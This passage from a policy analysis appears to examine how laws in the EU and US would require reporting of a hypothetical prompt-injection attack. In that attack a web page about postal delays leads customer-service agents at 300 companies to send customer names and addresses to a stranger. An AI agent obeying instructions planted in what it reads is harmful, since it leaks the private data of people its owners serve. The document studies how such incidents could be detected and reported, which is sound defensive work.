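| 15 minutes | The platform tells other platforms, labs, and search and page-fetching providers | Hash of the malicious paragraph, when it appeared and how many alerts there are; the address goes only to those who can block it |
| 1 hour | The platform tells the labs and search providers, in confidence | The saved text, which models followed it in tests, and what the agents did |
| 2 hours | Labs, search providers and other platforms reply | How many of their agents read the text, and any copies or reworded versions |
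| 2 hours | The platform tells the supermarket | The product and the times, with a request to hold suspicious orders and report unusual sales |
| 4 hours | Each platform tells the owners of its exposed agents | What to check and which passwords to change, without the malicious text |
| 6 hours | The platform tells the national response team, then the site owner | A summary for the team; the location of the line for the owner |
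| 24 hours | The platform and the labs tell the public | What happened, which products were affected, how to check an agent, and what is still uncertain |

The platform that noticed the attack should coordinate until another party explicitly takes over, so that nobody assumes someone else is doing it. If test agents show after 20 minutes that the page is harmless, the platform should withdraw the warning through the same channels. Owners whose agents may have leaked private data should hear in less than four hours, even if the platform can't yet say what was taken. Separate legal deadlines for notifying regulators and customers may require some of these messages earlier.

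The first public notice should give separate figures for agents exposed, compromised and harmed, and list the platforms they cover. Early figures will probably be wrong, and a single total would be hard to correct later. The notice may be the only warning that people who run their own agents get, because no platform can contact them.

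## Who must be told by law, and how quickly?

Suppose customer service agents at 300 companies, 180 of them across 20 EU countries and 120 in the United States, read the same web page about postal delays. Instructions on the page lead each agent to send a stranger the names, email addresses and home addresses of 40 customers. The records sent from 30 of the US companies also include driving licence numbers. The attack affects 12,000 people, but each company loses only 40 records.

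The table lists the main reporting duties that might apply. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection) | The company that decides how the data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | National data protection authority; also the people affected, if the risk is high | Yes |
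| NIS2 (EU network security) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | A significant incident: severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National response team or regulator | Yes, through national laws |
| DORA (EU finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major computer incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; two fuller reports follow | Financial regulator | Yes |
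| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available, or a month after notifying an incident | National response team and ENISA | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority or the AI Office | On paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
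| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations | A qualifying incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | No; the final rule was under White House review on 10 November |
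| US state breach laws | Companies that hold residents' data | A stranger obtains listed kinds of data, such as licence numbers | Varies; 30 days in California and New York | The residents affected, and often the state attorney general | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest AI models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
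| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of the largest AI models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No; it starts on 1 January 2027 |

### What the 300 companies owe

The GDPR gives the clearest answer for the 180 European companies. CADE Project's *EDPB adopts common template for GDPR data breach reports* explains that a breach can include accidental disclosure, so it doesn't matter that each agent used access its owner had given it. A company that knows only about its own 40 leaked addresses may decide in good faith that they put nobody at risk and not report the leak. That decision would be hard to defend once the company knew that the recipient had attacked 299 others.

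The 72 hours start when a company becomes aware of the breach. Because an agent's log may show only a successful, authorised request, many of the 180 would never become aware of it and so would never have to report it. A platform that handles the data on companies' behalf must tell each affected company about a breach without undue delay. If the platform discovers the leak at 9:00 on Monday and tells its customers at 13:00, their reports are due by 13:00 on Thursday. This duty doesn't require the platform to tell any authority how many customers it has notified.

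US state laws mostly don't cover names and home addresses, so 90 of the 120 US companies probably don't have to notify anyone about losing the same information that the European companies have to report. The other 30 must tell their customers about the licence numbers. Which law applies depends on where each customer lives, so a car rental company whose 40 customers live in 12 states has to check 12 laws. California requires a report to its attorney general only when a breach affects more than 500 residents, and none of these breaches could be that large. New York requires one however many residents are affected.

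The shops and car rental companies would probably not have to report the incident to the US federal government. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. CISA proposed a rule for critical infrastructure in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Even when the rule takes effect, it will not cover most shops and car rental companies.

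### Where the answer is unclear

The Cyber Resilience Act matters most for an attack on a fleet of agents, because one report from a manufacturer could cover every customer who uses its agent. But the manufacturer might not have to file one. The Act covers software that people install and the remote services this software depends on, so it probably covers a browser or desktop agent but may not cover an agent that runs entirely on a platform's website.

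It is also debatable whether an agent's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is a vulnerability. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover it. But a company could argue, as Amazon did about AgentCore's permissions, that its product worked as documented. The other reporting trigger, a severe incident, may fit better because it includes incidents that harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) confirms that manufacturers have had to report both kinds of event since 11 September.

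The AI Act is also unclear, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk but not the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents. That duty has formally applied since August 2026, but the systems it concerns have no binding classification until December 2027 at the earliest. Most customer service agents wouldn't be high-risk even then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market before the new dates are covered only if someone substantially modifies them. The exception is systems for public authorities, which have until 2030 to comply.

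Article 55 already applies to labs with the most capable models, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the July amendments did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. A "serious incident" includes an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so leaking 12,000 addresses could qualify. The lab could argue that its model wasn't the cause, because the attacker wrote the page and the deployers granted the access. Labs that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have up to 15 days to first report such an infringement, far longer than the attack would last.

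The amendments also divide future Article 73 reports between the AI Office and national authorities. A lab that builds a high-risk agent on its own model will usually report to the AI Office, while another company that builds one on the same model will usually report to a national authority. The AI Office has to pass its reports to the authority in the provider's country, but reports on two agents compromised by the same page could still end up in separate files.

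California's SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The 12,000 people would have to lose an average of more than $83,000 each to reach that sum. The law's other reporting triggers require a death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, so it won't change this when it takes effect in January.

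### Would any authority recognise one attack?

Suppose one in ten of the 300 companies attacked notices its leak and makes every report the law requires. That gives 18 reports in Europe. Of the 12 US companies that notice, about three hold licence numbers and so must notify anyone. The attack then produces about 21 legally required notices.

Nobody receives all the reports. If each of the 18 European reports is equally likely to go to any of 20 national authorities, each authority gets fewer than one on average, and probably only one or two get three or more. European authorities together also receive several hundred unrelated breach notifications each day. One company may report a software fault and another an email sent to the wrong person, because neither knows about the web page.

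Under EU rules for banks and some digital companies, several small incidents at the same company can count as one reportable incident if they have the same apparent cause, occur within six months and are serious enough together. If the same page causes one small leak at each of ten banks, the banks may not have to report them, even though a single bank that suffered all ten might.

ENISA has the best chance of seeing the pattern. It would receive any report an agent's manufacturer made under the Cyber Resilience Act. It also gets incident summaries under NIS2, but these are anonymised and come only every three months. So Europe's chance of recognising the attack quickly depends heavily on whether one manufacturer notices it and decides the Act applies.

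When CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, it said that better data would help it connect activity that otherwise looks like separate incidents. That is the right aim, but CISA would lack the reports it needs because the form would be voluntary for all 120 US companies.

### A common report format

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that companies report incidents under several EU laws through one entry point. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) supports this and also argues for a single template, because different timelines force companies to file premature updates. For the attack on 300 companies, the main benefit would be that the reports could be compared. If all 18 European reports reached one database and included the hash of the malicious paragraph, ordinary software could link them in seconds.

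In their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden object to a central system for reporting incidents. They argue that companies already trust their national response teams, which help victims as well as collecting reports. Most companies operate in only one or a few countries, so a central system would bring them little benefit. A database of incidents from 27 countries would also be a valuable target for attackers. The governments prefer an ENISA website that directs each company to the right national form and stores no reports.

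The six governments' security concern is serious if the database holds full reports, because that would put every victim's weaknesses in one place. It is much weaker if national teams keep the full reports and share only the source's hash, the time and the number of companies affected. The website would help a company find the right form, but it wouldn't help anyone find the common cause. The six governments also favour common deadlines, templates and a shared set of data, which could be enough if the shared data includes what the agent had read.

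The governments have largely prevailed so far. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council, which represents the member states, chose national entry points in October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted on 3 November that no existing duty had changed.

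Part of the same proposal could make linked losses harder to see. Conventus Law explains that companies would have to report only personal data breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. A leak of 40 home addresses might well fall below that threshold. The change would spare companies a lot of paperwork, but most of the 18 European reports could go unfiled.

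Reporting forms also need categories that fit attacks on agents. CISA's new form asks about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. An agent that followed instructions on a web page doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so 12 companies might describe the same event in four ways. EU data protection authorities are working on a common template for breach notifications, which they opened for comment in June. In *EDPB common template for breach notifications* (2026), DLA Piper expects the template to streamline reporting but warns that it could also make matters more complex for businesses.

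### A duty to report attacks across customers

Even with a better form, victims can't report a compromise they never notice. A law could instead require a lab or platform to report when it confirms that one document has compromised agents at, say, ten or more customers. No law in the table clearly does this. If one platform hosted 30 of the 300 companies, its report could cover all 30, even though only about three would have noticed anything themselves.

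Companies already complain about duplicate reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a US government panel that heard how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. If each of the 300 companies spent 20 hours on each of two reports, they would spend 12,000 hours reporting the same attack. Requiring platforms to report too would add to this work unless the platform's report replaced some of the others. The platform could report the shared facts about the attack, and each company would then report only whose data it had lost.

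Monitoring costs money, and a duty to notify that begins when a platform confirms an attack gives platforms a reason not to look for one. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of monitoring, but that would be hardest on small platforms and might mean storing more private conversations. Limiting the duty to large labs and platforms would avoid some of these problems and still cover most agents.

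Early reports can also be wrong or dangerous. An authority that received every false alarm would soon stop reading them, so platforms should confirm an attack with test agents before reporting it. The first report should also leave out the malicious text, in case the report leaks. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a national response team can, in exceptional cases, delay passing a report to its counterparts for security reasons (European Commission, *CRA reporting*).

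Companies may also write less candid reports if plaintiffs could use them in a lawsuit. A US law protects companies from liability when they voluntarily share threat information, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Mandatory reports would need similar protection, but customers should still be able to sue over the leak itself.

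Any national duty would still not cover victims abroad. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international principles on AI that would include disclosure of risks and incidents, and Britain plans to pursue them during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The principles wouldn't oblige a platform to report anything, but they could help if governments used them to agree on what counts as a single attack across many companies and on a few facts that every report should contain.
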